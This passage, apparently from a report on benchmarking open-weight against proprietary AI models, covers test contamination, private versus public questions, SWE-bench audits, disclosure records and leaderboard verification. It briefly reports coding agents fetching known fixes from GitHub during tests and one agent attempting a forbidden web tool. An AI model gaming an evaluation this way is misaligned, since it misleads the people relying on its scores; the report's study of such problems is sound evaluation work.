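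Publishing a list of removed models is the easiest remedy, and Arena has largely adopted it. The list would be more useful if it gave the date of each model's last regular battles, because a rating from 2024 reflects what users asked in 2024. Singh and colleagues would go further and retire the weakest 30% within each group of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. That would protect open models as a group, but could mean removing a strong proprietary model while keeping a weaker open one. Keeping a few older models of each kind in regular battles would improve the ratings more, because these models link new entries to removed ones.

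## Choosing between public and private test questions

When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can try out variants on them and can also train on them, on purpose or by accident. An evaluator can prevent most of this by keeping the questions or the answers secret, but then outsiders can't repeat the test or look for mistakes in it.

Leaderboards have been moving towards private test questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of its Intelligence Index based on private test sets from 20% to 40%, to make the index harder for AI companies to game. Version 5, in October, raised the share to 60%. At the same time, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. There is some evidence that open-weight developers had fitted their models to public tests and that private questions exposed this, but little of it comes from the index itself.

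### What memorized answers do to a comparison

Suppose a model can solve a share p of a benchmark's tasks by its own ability, and has also memorized the answers to a share c of them, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. Its score is

p + c(1 − p).

A model that can solve 60% of the tasks and has memorized 10% of the answers scores 64%. If an equally good rival has memorized nothing, contamination alone creates a 4-point lead.

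Contamination also distorts the comparison when it affects both models equally. If both have memorized 30% of the answers, a model that can solve 80% of the tasks scores 86%, and one that can solve 60% scores 72%. The 20-point gap shrinks to 14 points. A public test can therefore make open-weight models look closer to proprietary ones than they are, even if the developers of both were equally careful.

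### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests either required details missing from the bug report, like the function name in pylint-4551, or checked for extra features that weren't in the report.

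If no model could honestly pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, so this case alone is weak evidence that the model had been exposed to the benchmark.

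For more direct evidence, OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked the most serious cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could recite parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini reproduced the fix for Django's username bug, including the `\Z`, from only the identifier `django__django-11099`.

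This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the exposure added, and it tested only proprietary models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since contamination can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open ones. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether open-weight models had gained more than proprietary ones.

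OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later, after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed them more closely and judged 200 broken, while panels of five engineers put the number at 249.

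OpenAI could find these faults because it had the tasks and the tests. A private benchmark may have just as many faults, but outsiders could not find them. Artificial Analysis, for instance, had to revise ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience, its own largely private test of knowledge.

### Agents that look up the answer

An agent can look up an answer during the test even if it hasn't memorized it. The fixes for SWE-bench's bugs are on GitHub, so Liu and Han blocked internet access after their early runs. Agents fetched a fix in 71% of attempts, but this figure covers only DeepSeek and Qwen models, so it can't show whether open-weight models look up answers more often than proprietary ones.

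Cutting off web access has side effects. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks whose grading needs a public web service, and they had to install part of OpenCode in advance because it normally downloads a program on first use. SWE-rebench, a leaderboard of recent coding tasks, found in November 2025 that Claude Code occasionally tried to use a forbidden web tool or ask the user for approval, then ran out of time. It failed one or two of 47 tasks this way.

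A ban on web search is also harder to enforce on a proprietary service. Some services can search the web from the company's own servers, so a block on the evaluator's machine won't stop them. The SWE-rebench team switches off the built-in search in Claude Code and Codex. The coding agent Junie had no such switch, so the team checked the agent's work by hand.

### Who gets to see a private question

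To test a proprietary model, an evaluator normally has to send every question to the company that built it. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't verify this. An open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own hardware. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that no data then has to go back to the developer.

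Many evaluators run open models on rented hardware. In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle (2026) explains that Epoch AI, METR (an evaluation group) and Ihle's own benchmark, WeirdML, all use independent hosts for Chinese open-weight models to keep private questions away from the models' developers. But a faulty host can lower a model's score, so this precaution may widen the measured gap between open and proprietary models, particularly on private tests.

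Grading can also expose private questions. To grade AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sends the task's instructions, one item of the marking scheme and the tested model's work to a judge model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies therefore receive parts of a private test even when the tested model is a competitor's open-weight model. AutomationBench-AA, which is also private, avoids this by checking results with ordinary code.

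### What changed in the October index

The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi's weights when version 5 came out on 27 October, so the gap to the best model people could already download was 26 points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi's weights came out eight days later, which made the 26-point figure out of date.

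Artificial Analysis gives separate scores for several of the nine tests.

| Test | Share of index | Private? | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | Yes | 72% | 45% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 46% | 28% | 18 |
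| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | None |

The widest gaps are on two tests that are not private, whereas we would expect them on private tests if keeping questions private had revealed weaknesses in the open-weight models. Opus 5.5 beat Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 59%. After weighting, these leads account for about 7 of the 12 points between the two models on the whole index, although the two tests make up only a quarter of it.

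Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, and a public test that models have had little time to learn works much like a private one. This reasoning applies less well to HLE-Diamond, which is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions had been public for much longer.

The Terminal-Bench 4.0 results fit the suspicion better. Kimi came first on this public test, ahead of every proprietary model, but scored only 34% on the science tasks, which also take place in a terminal. The two tests require different knowledge, though, so a model could legitimately do well on one and badly on the other.

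Version 5 changed the tasks, their weights and the scale all at once. It dropped three tests, added two and made others harder. Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 physics questions in CritPt, for example, because seven frontier models had solved them in every attempt. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 16 points on the remaining 40. If Kimi can solve the other 30 as well, the lead on all 70 would be about 9 points. Removing easy questions can therefore widen a gap even if the models haven't changed.

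The gains from extra reasoning effort stretched in the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, they were roughly one and a half to two times as large on version 5 as on version 4.3. If the open-weight gap had stretched by similar amounts, it would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6. So the harder scale probably explains part of the increase to 12, and the new mix of tests may explain much of the rest.

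### Better evidence of fitting to public tests

Ihle compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, using data up to May 2026. For each benchmark, Ihle chose a series of scores, usually 5 points apart, and measured how many months passed between the first proprietary model to reach each score and the first open-weight one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached some of the same scores 4.3 months later. Open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 on the private ones.

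Ihle suggests that open-weight developers filter benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, train for the tests, or both. Timing may also contribute, because a model that reaches a score six months later has had six more months of web pages about the benchmark to learn from.

But the two groups of benchmarks also measure different things, since all three reasoning benchmarks are private. Several of the public ones, such as MMLU, use scores that developers reported themselves, and the independent hosts may have lowered some open-weight scores on the private tests. The difference of about four months is therefore probably larger than the effect of fitting alone.

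Recent questions offer another check, because a model can't have trained on a task that didn't yet exist. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025, using the same harness throughout. Every model did worse on the new tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and the December 2024 version from 35.2% to 21.9%.

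The new tasks may simply have been harder, since nobody had picked out the faulty ones by hand. The change in the order of the two DeepSeek versions is more informative. The later version led by 4.5 points on the old public tasks but trailed by 0.6 on the new ones, as one would expect if it had seen more of the old tasks. But the team included no proprietary models in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether their scores would have dropped as much.

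SWE-rebench's later results suggest the opposite. On 57 tasks from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% and the open-weight GLM-5 solved 62.8%. Both models came out that month, so neither had much chance to train on the tasks. If GLM-5's ability had come mainly from training on public tests, GLM-5 should have fallen much further behind. With only 57 tasks, though, each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true gap could be several times larger than 2.5 points or could favour GLM-5.

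Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do, because they want to seem close behind. But it rejects the idea that this focus alone explains their results. The evidence above fits that view. Open-weight models probably gain somewhat more from public tests, but nobody has measured how much.

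### Why estimates of the gap differ

Most other estimates express the gap in time, based on when a proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka did this with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's general index of ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for particular skills.

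| Estimate | Measured on | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Ihle, May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Its own cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months |
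| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they were made on different dates. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the first proprietary model to reach its score. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate dates from 16 October, before Kimi's weights were available, and is based on GLM-5.3. Estimates also depend on which models are included. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December.

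The gap also depends on the skill being tested. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed as well on short cybersecurity tasks as a proprietary model released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap AISI measured was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed, while the gap on Epoch AI's general index grew slightly.

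Differences of a month or so mean little. In the data behind the general index, Epoch AI gives the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

A gap in points can't be converted directly into months either. The 12-point gap in October and the 93-day lag in December are both for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When proprietary models improve quickly, a large difference in ability corresponds to a lag of only a few months, so a short lag doesn't mean the open-weight model is nearly as good.

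### Companies that pay for tests or write them

A private test may be unfair if some of the companies it ranks have seen the questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, and had access to its questions. Ihle counts this among the clearest biases in the private benchmarks, along with ARC Prize's need to send its semi-private tasks through companies' APIs. Both could raise the scores of proprietary models and make their lead over open models look larger. Access doesn't prove that a company trained on the questions. An evaluator who accepts such funding can reduce suspicion by withholding some questions from the funder and publishing separate scores for the shared and withheld questions.

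Companies that sell agents also write tests. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, wrote FrontierCode 2.0 and keeps its 132 tasks private. The test makes up 15% of the October index. Artificial Analysis runs the models in its own harness, so Cognition can't choose which runs to publish. But Cognition chose the tasks, and it would know the questions if it entered its own model.

A company's internal benchmark deserves less trust because the company being scored also runs the test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and didn't disclose what the test contains. The coding company Cursor has likewise promoted its model with scores on its own CursorBench.

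SWE-rebench has a possible conflict of interest that could favour open-weight models, because Nebius, the company behind it, earns money by hosting them. But the team links to the code changes behind its tasks and has published the problems, so a sceptic can check whether it chose them fairly.

### Middle courses

An evaluator can keep most of a test private and publish a sample that matches it. Artificial Analysis did this with AA-Omniscience, choosing the public questions so that models score about the same on them as on the private ones. Outsiders can check the sample for bad questions and run it themselves. If a later model does clearly better on the sample than on the private questions, it has probably trained on the sample. Equal scores for today's models don't show that they haven't, however, because Artificial Analysis picked the sample to produce equal scores.

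Fresh questions let an evaluator publish everything, but they take constant work and become outdated as new models are released. Badertdinov and colleagues automated the work, extracting 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Each task has tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Their leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks from before the model's release. GLM-5.1, for example, came out in April 2026 and was tested on tasks from February, so its result would be marked.

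Automation also lets faulty tasks through. The AI model that judges whether a task's tests are fair agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time. Since February 2026, the SWE-rebench team has supplied some tasks with the names of functions that their tests call, which prevents failures like the one in pylint-4551. An agent with web access can still look up the answer to a fresh task, because a new fix is on GitHub as soon as the programmers accept it.

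An evaluator could also publish its private questions when it retires them, together with every model's saved answers. Outsiders could then find broken tests and rescore the results, even for proprietary models that no longer exist. But they would find the mistakes only after buyers had relied on the scores.

An outside audit can find flaws in private questions sooner, if the evaluator shows the questions to independent reviewers who agree to keep them secret. This takes a lot of work. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes what reviewers found and removed, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard, and criticizes OpenAI for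 publishing the overall results of its audits but not its verdict on each task.

The best test for a leaderboard that ranks open-weight and proprietary models together is a private one with a matched public sample. Outsiders should audit the test before launch, and the evaluator should publish it in full when it is retired. Graders for the private questions should run on the evaluator's own machines wherever possible, so that testing one company's model doesn't send the marking scheme to another company. The leaderboard should also list public and private scores in separate columns, because a single weighted average hides the fact that a model does well only on questions it could have been trained on.

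## What to publish with an entry and what leaderboards can require

An evaluator can keep test questions private and still publish exactly how it ran the test. Few publish this, even when the questions are public. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

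### What entries leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then checked how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about their tests. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, and the other four introduce older static ones, such as MMLU, in which a model answers without using tools. Each paper could score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields.

| Average disclosure score | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
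| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper disclosed what it cost to run the models. Removing the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, would slightly lower the agent papers' average, to 0.36, so the field doesn't pull that average down, contrary to what Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest.

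One person did all the scoring and was not always consistent. A paper introducing a static benchmark got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used in training, while the original SWE-bench paper reported the same kind of information and got zero. The researchers estimate that a second scorer might change two or three marks. Changing three marks by half a point each would move the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would probably remain. But these papers introduce benchmarks, so their scores don't measure how much a typical leaderboard entry discloses.

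Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. They looked for a few basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the temperature and the limit on answer length, and found at least one missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a model's results on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only what reached the researchers' database, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in an appendix may count as missing.

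Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, which the 5% threshold does not account for.

### Who submits to SWE-bench

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, used papers, blog posts and LinkedIn pages to trace who submitted 79 entries to SWE-bench Lite and 133 to SWE-bench Verified, up to September 2025. Companies submitted 41% of the Lite entries and 56% of the Verified entries, and many of these companies had fewer than 50 employees. Academic teams submitted 32% of the entries on each leaderboard.

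| Leaderboard and code | Entries | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, open | 53 | 30.3% | 60.3% |
| Lite, closed | 26 | 35.7% | 55.0% |
| Verified, open | 82 | 46.1% | 75.2% |
| Verified, closed | 51 | 52.2% | 76.8% |

An entry counts as open here if the submitted system's code is public, even if the system calls a proprietary model. Most entries used proprietary models. The best Verified entry that used only open-weight models ran on Qwen3 and scored 69.6%. Timing may partly explain why closed entries had higher medians. Academics, who usually publish their code, made the earliest submissions, when scores were around 20% at most.

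Eighteen of the Verified entries don't name a model, and one of them scored 65.8%. Readers can't tell whether these entries used open-weight or proprietary models. Martinez and Franch also warn that a team may try several models and submit only the best result.

The harness is even harder to identify. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines SWE-bench data retrieved in July 2026. It reports that each submission's data file has a tag for the model, but the researchers had to work out the harness from the entry's name. They found 34 harnesses and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairings, so two entries with different models often have different harnesses too.

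### A record that makes an entry repeatable

Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for recording a run and short patches that make two open harnesses fill in that record automatically. They prefer this to stricter peer review because every zero in their audit came from an omission, not a false statement.

The table below extends their template and fills it in for the two invented models from the earlier example. Alder, the open-weight model, solved 62 of 100 tasks in its best harness, and Birch, the proprietary one, solved 70. The other details are also invented. The container digest is a fingerprint of the exact software image in which the test ran, and it changes whenever the image's contents change. A label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest.

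| Field | Alder | Birch | What Birch's entry cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and subset | CodeTasks 1.2, all 100 tasks | The same | Nothing missing |
| Grader | Version 1.2.3 | The same | Nothing missing |
| Model version and run date | Revision 4be9 of the weights, 12 November 2026 | birch-2026-10-01, 12 November 2026 | The weights, or proof that the company hasn't changed them |
| Host | The evaluator's server, vLLM, 8-bit precision | The company's API | The chips, precision and serving software |
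| Prompts | Full text | The evaluator's prompt | Instructions that the company adds |
| Harness | OpenFix, commit a41d | Birch Code 3.2 | The source code |
| Container digest | sha256:9f02… | sha256:c37b… | A digest for software on the company's servers |
| Compute budget | High reasoning effort, 2 million tokens and one hour per task | The same | Proof that the servers applied the effort setting |
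| Attempts | Three runs, one patch per task in each | The same | Proof that the servers made no extra attempts |
| Per-task outputs | Patches, grader results, full logs with reasoning | Patches, grader results, tool calls | The full reasoning text |
| Cost per task | 900,000 tokens, $0.40 at the server's hourly rate | 600,000 tokens, $1.90 at list price | An independent token count |

Birch's developer could fill some of these gaps without releasing the weights. If it published the harness and prompts, outsiders could run Alder in Birch's harness and find out how much of the 8-point lead comes from the model.

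An entry for an open-weight model can be incomplete too. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that some left out details such as the number of runs.

Small fields in the record can matter. Epoch AI tests models on only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. A system that solves 80% of those and would have failed the other 16 would score 77.4% on the full set. Epoch AI discloses the subset, so readers can allow for this. Other settings can also differ between harness versions. The SWE-bench team set the temperature to zero where possible in version 1.x of mini-SWE-agent, but leaves it unset in version 2.x.

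Per-task outputs are often the only way to find out why two scores differ. *Every Eval Ever* reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones question by question. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same procedure for selecting questions but got different ones, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official records for the open-weight model Pythia contained empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

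### SWE-bench's rule of November 2025

SWE-bench also restricts who can submit. Under a rule dated 18 November 2025, its Verified and Multilingual leaderboards accept submissions only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the project's repository. Entrants must supply their predictions, execution logs and readable reasoning traces, and the project publishes the logs and traces for download.

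The rule makes new entries much easier to check, because outsiders can read the method, run the code and search the logs for leaked answers. The rule also stops companies from using an uncheckable entry as an advertisement.

Martinez and Franch's figures give a rough estimate of what the leaderboard loses under the rule. Companies had submitted 74 of the 133 Verified entries. If the rule had applied from the start and excluded all of them, the best entry from a purely academic team would have scored 67.6%, compared with 76.8% for the actual leader. By their percentages, though, about 28 of the 74 company entries had public code. A rule that required open code from everyone would have kept 82 entries and a best score of 75.2%. Excluding companies therefore removes more entries than excluding closed code and lowers the best score far more, at least before counting the publication requirement.

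Proprietary models can still appear, because an academic team can use one in an open harness and the SWE-bench team tests proprietary models itself for the Bash Only view. But commercial agents no longer appear, so the leaderboard is less useful to someone choosing a coding product. Peer review can also take months, and the models in an entry may be out of date by then.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* found no submissions from 2026 in the data it retrieved in July of that year. The rule may have caused this, but interest in Verified was falling anyway after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February.

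The rule suits a research leaderboard, where readers want to learn from each entry's method, but it is too strict for one that compares open-weight and proprietary systems. Such a leaderboard could require open code in one division and list closed commercial systems in another, much as MLPerf separates its divisions.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a softer rule. Its checklist, reprinted in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), accepts that access to a closed model may be limited but expects other researchers to have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". A leaderboard could adopt the same standard if it specified which paths count.

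### Organizer runs, required logs and verified marks

The most direct approach is for the leaderboard's organizer to run every test. Entrants then can't choose their best run or misreport a setting, and the organizer can fill in most of the record. But the organizer has to pay for everything, and a complicated commercial agent may not work properly without its developer's help. This approach therefore suits models in a locked harness better than finished products.

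If entrants run the tests themselves, the leaderboard can require them to publish full logs. Outsiders can then look for extra attempts, internet searches and grading errors, even when the agent's code is secret. But they have to trust that the entrant submitted complete logs from the named system. Logs are stronger evidence when the organizer also reruns a few tasks.

Many leaderboards mark results that somebody has checked, but the marks mean different things:

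- On SWE-bench, a mark shows that the team ran the entry or checked the run directly.
- On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, "verified" means that the leaderboard's own team reproduced the result.
- Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* gives a "verified" badge to a test that ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect.
- The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* promises a "verified checkmark" to organizations that submit through their own Hugging Face account.

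The EvalEval checkmark confirms who sent the score, but not that the score is right. Hugging Face's badge is stronger evidence, but its stated condition doesn't require the person who starts the run to be independent of the model's developer. Yet the *Hub documentation* describes the corresponding data field as showing whether a result has been "independently verified". Leaderboards would do better to replace "verified" with a short description, such as "organizer reran all 500 tasks".

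A leaderboard can also refuse to compare entries whose conditions don't match. In *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven published systems that write reviews of biomedical research. A conventional statistical analysis found a winner in 14 of the 21 possible pairs. But only the top system had received the bibliography of the review it was supposed to write. When the researchers required the same inputs and the same underlying model, they refused 11 of the 21 comparisons, including all six involving the top system. Seven of the 14 apparent wins were among those 11.

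Their method decides which pairs are comparable before anyone looks at the scores. It then ranks one system above another only if

score gap > sampling error + largest possible effect of unmatched conditions.

Suppose the sampling error is 3 points and a difference in time limits could be worth up to 2. A 4-point lead then remains undecided, because the two together could account for it. If nobody can keep the possible effect of a mismatch below a threshold set in advance, the leaderboard's operators refuse the comparison.

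On a general leaderboard, this would give developers a reason to disclose. An entry with an unknown compute budget could stay on the page but would not be ranked against entries with known budgets. The largest possible effect would be hard to estimate, because the harness studies show that the same change can shift one model's score by almost nothing and another's by 10 points.

### An open-weight baseline beside every proprietary result

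Baltes and colleagues recommend that researchers who can choose their models include at least one open-weight model as a baseline, and preferably an open-source one. Siddiq and colleagues make a similar recommendation for studies of proprietary models. Applied to a leaderboard, this would mean that anyone who submits a result for a proprietary model also submits one for an open-weight model, run on the same tasks with the same grader and harness.

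The baseline lets outsiders check the rest of the test. If they rerun the open-weight model and get about the same score, the published tasks, harness and grader probably work as described. A very different score is a reason to distrust the proprietary result too. If both models are rerun a few months later and only the proprietary model's score falls sharply, the company has probably changed its service.

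A baseline can't confirm the proprietary score, since a company could report the open-weight result honestly and still exaggerate its own. It also can't be run in a commercial harness that accepts only the company's models. Baltes and colleagues note that open-weight models can need expensive hardware and technical skill, and they allow exceptions. Researchers who benchmark models without an open baseline should explain why and make sure others can use their evaluation software with open models.

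The baseline needs to solve a fair share of the tasks, because a model that fails nearly all of them would still score close to zero if the grader were broken. It doesn't need to be the strongest open-weight model available.

### Shared formats and community reporting

Records are much more useful if they all have the same format. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a database with a shared format. It stores who ran a test, how they accessed the model, the settings, what the score means and, optionally, the output for each question. It can convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. The Coalition says the database has grown to about 229,000 results.

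The format accepts incomplete records and leaves unknown settings visibly blank. A stricter format would have kept out most existing results. On average across the 31 kinds of source in the database, only 23% of results include the temperature, and Every Eval Ever expects some labs to keep omitting settings for proprietary systems. The database also keeps conflicting scores, such as those for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, instead of choosing between them. Evaluation Cards presents the same data and lists what is missing, but doesn't grade anyone.

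Hugging Face's Community Evals, which began the same month, requires much less. A valid result needs only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, source, benchmark revision and set-up notes are optional. A converter from the EvalEval Coalition can add a link from a Community Evals score to the full record, but so far it handles only four benchmarks, none of which tests agents.

Community Evals also has two weaknesses for comparing open-weight and proprietary models. It stores scores with the model's files on Hugging Face, and the converter excludes any model without a page there, presumably including most proprietary ones. Developers can hide results on their own model pages, so an outsider's unflattering score might disappear from the model's page, although it could remain in the Every Eval Ever database. Every Eval Ever is therefore the better foundation for a mixed leaderboard,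 and Community Evals is a convenient way to show some of its contents.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an entry secret. A harness may contain months of work, and a better one can raise a model's score substantially. A company that had to publish its harness would give that advantage to its rivals.

Publishing logs creates a related problem because competitors can train their models on the reasoning and tool calls in them. Anthropic already tries to detect customers who use Claude this way. If a leaderboard required complete reasoning traces, Anthropic would have to publish material that it tries to keep competitors from training on.

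Publication can also create security risks. Reading a product's safety instructions can help people get around them. Logs from a cybersecurity test may contain a working attack, and logs from any private test reveal its questions.

These reasons justify withholding the harness code, the company's prompts and some of the logs, but not the benchmark version, run date, number of attempts, time limit or cost, which give a competitor little help. A company can also publish a fingerprint of a secret prompt or harness without revealing its contents. An auditor who later sees the original can then confirm that it is the one the company used.

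Martinez and Franch recommend a short list of requirements because they worry that asking for more information could discourage companies from entering. Their only evidence is that SWE-bench required little and attracted many companies, which might have entered even if it had required more. The 28 or so company entries with public code suggest that some companies will accept much more disclosure, though these may be the ones with the least to lose.

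### Confidential review by a third party

A confidential review could reconcile some of these interests. The company would give an independent reviewer the harness as a sealed software image, along with its prompts and complete logs. The reviewer would check that all of these match the published fingerprints, read a sample of the logs and rerun some tasks on its own machines. It would then publish what it checked and what it found, but not the secret material.

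A small rerun can catch only large errors. In Liu and Han's tests, repeating an unchanged run changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks. At that rate, the difference between a company's results and a reviewer's rerun of 50 tasks has a standard error of about √(0.13/50), or 5 percentage points. The reviewer would probably notice a 15-point exaggeration but not a 5-point one. Rerunning all 500 tasks of a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points but cost ten times as much.

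The reviewer would still reach the model through the company's API, so it couldn't confirm which weights were running without access to the company's servers. Readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, which would be hard if the company chose and paid the reviewer. The leaderboard should therefore choose the reviewer and pay it from a fund that all commercial entrants contribute to. Outsiders can't repeat even a good review, so it is weaker evidence than open code and weights.

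A mixed leaderboard should require the harmless fields from everyone, along with per-task results and an open-weight baseline wherever the harness allows one. Entrants who publish their code and logs would need no further review. Those who keep them secret would have to provide fingerprints and pass a confidential review before being ranked. Their entries would show how many tasks the reviewer reran. Small companies may find even a shared review fee too high, so the leaderboard could list their unreviewed entries without a rank.
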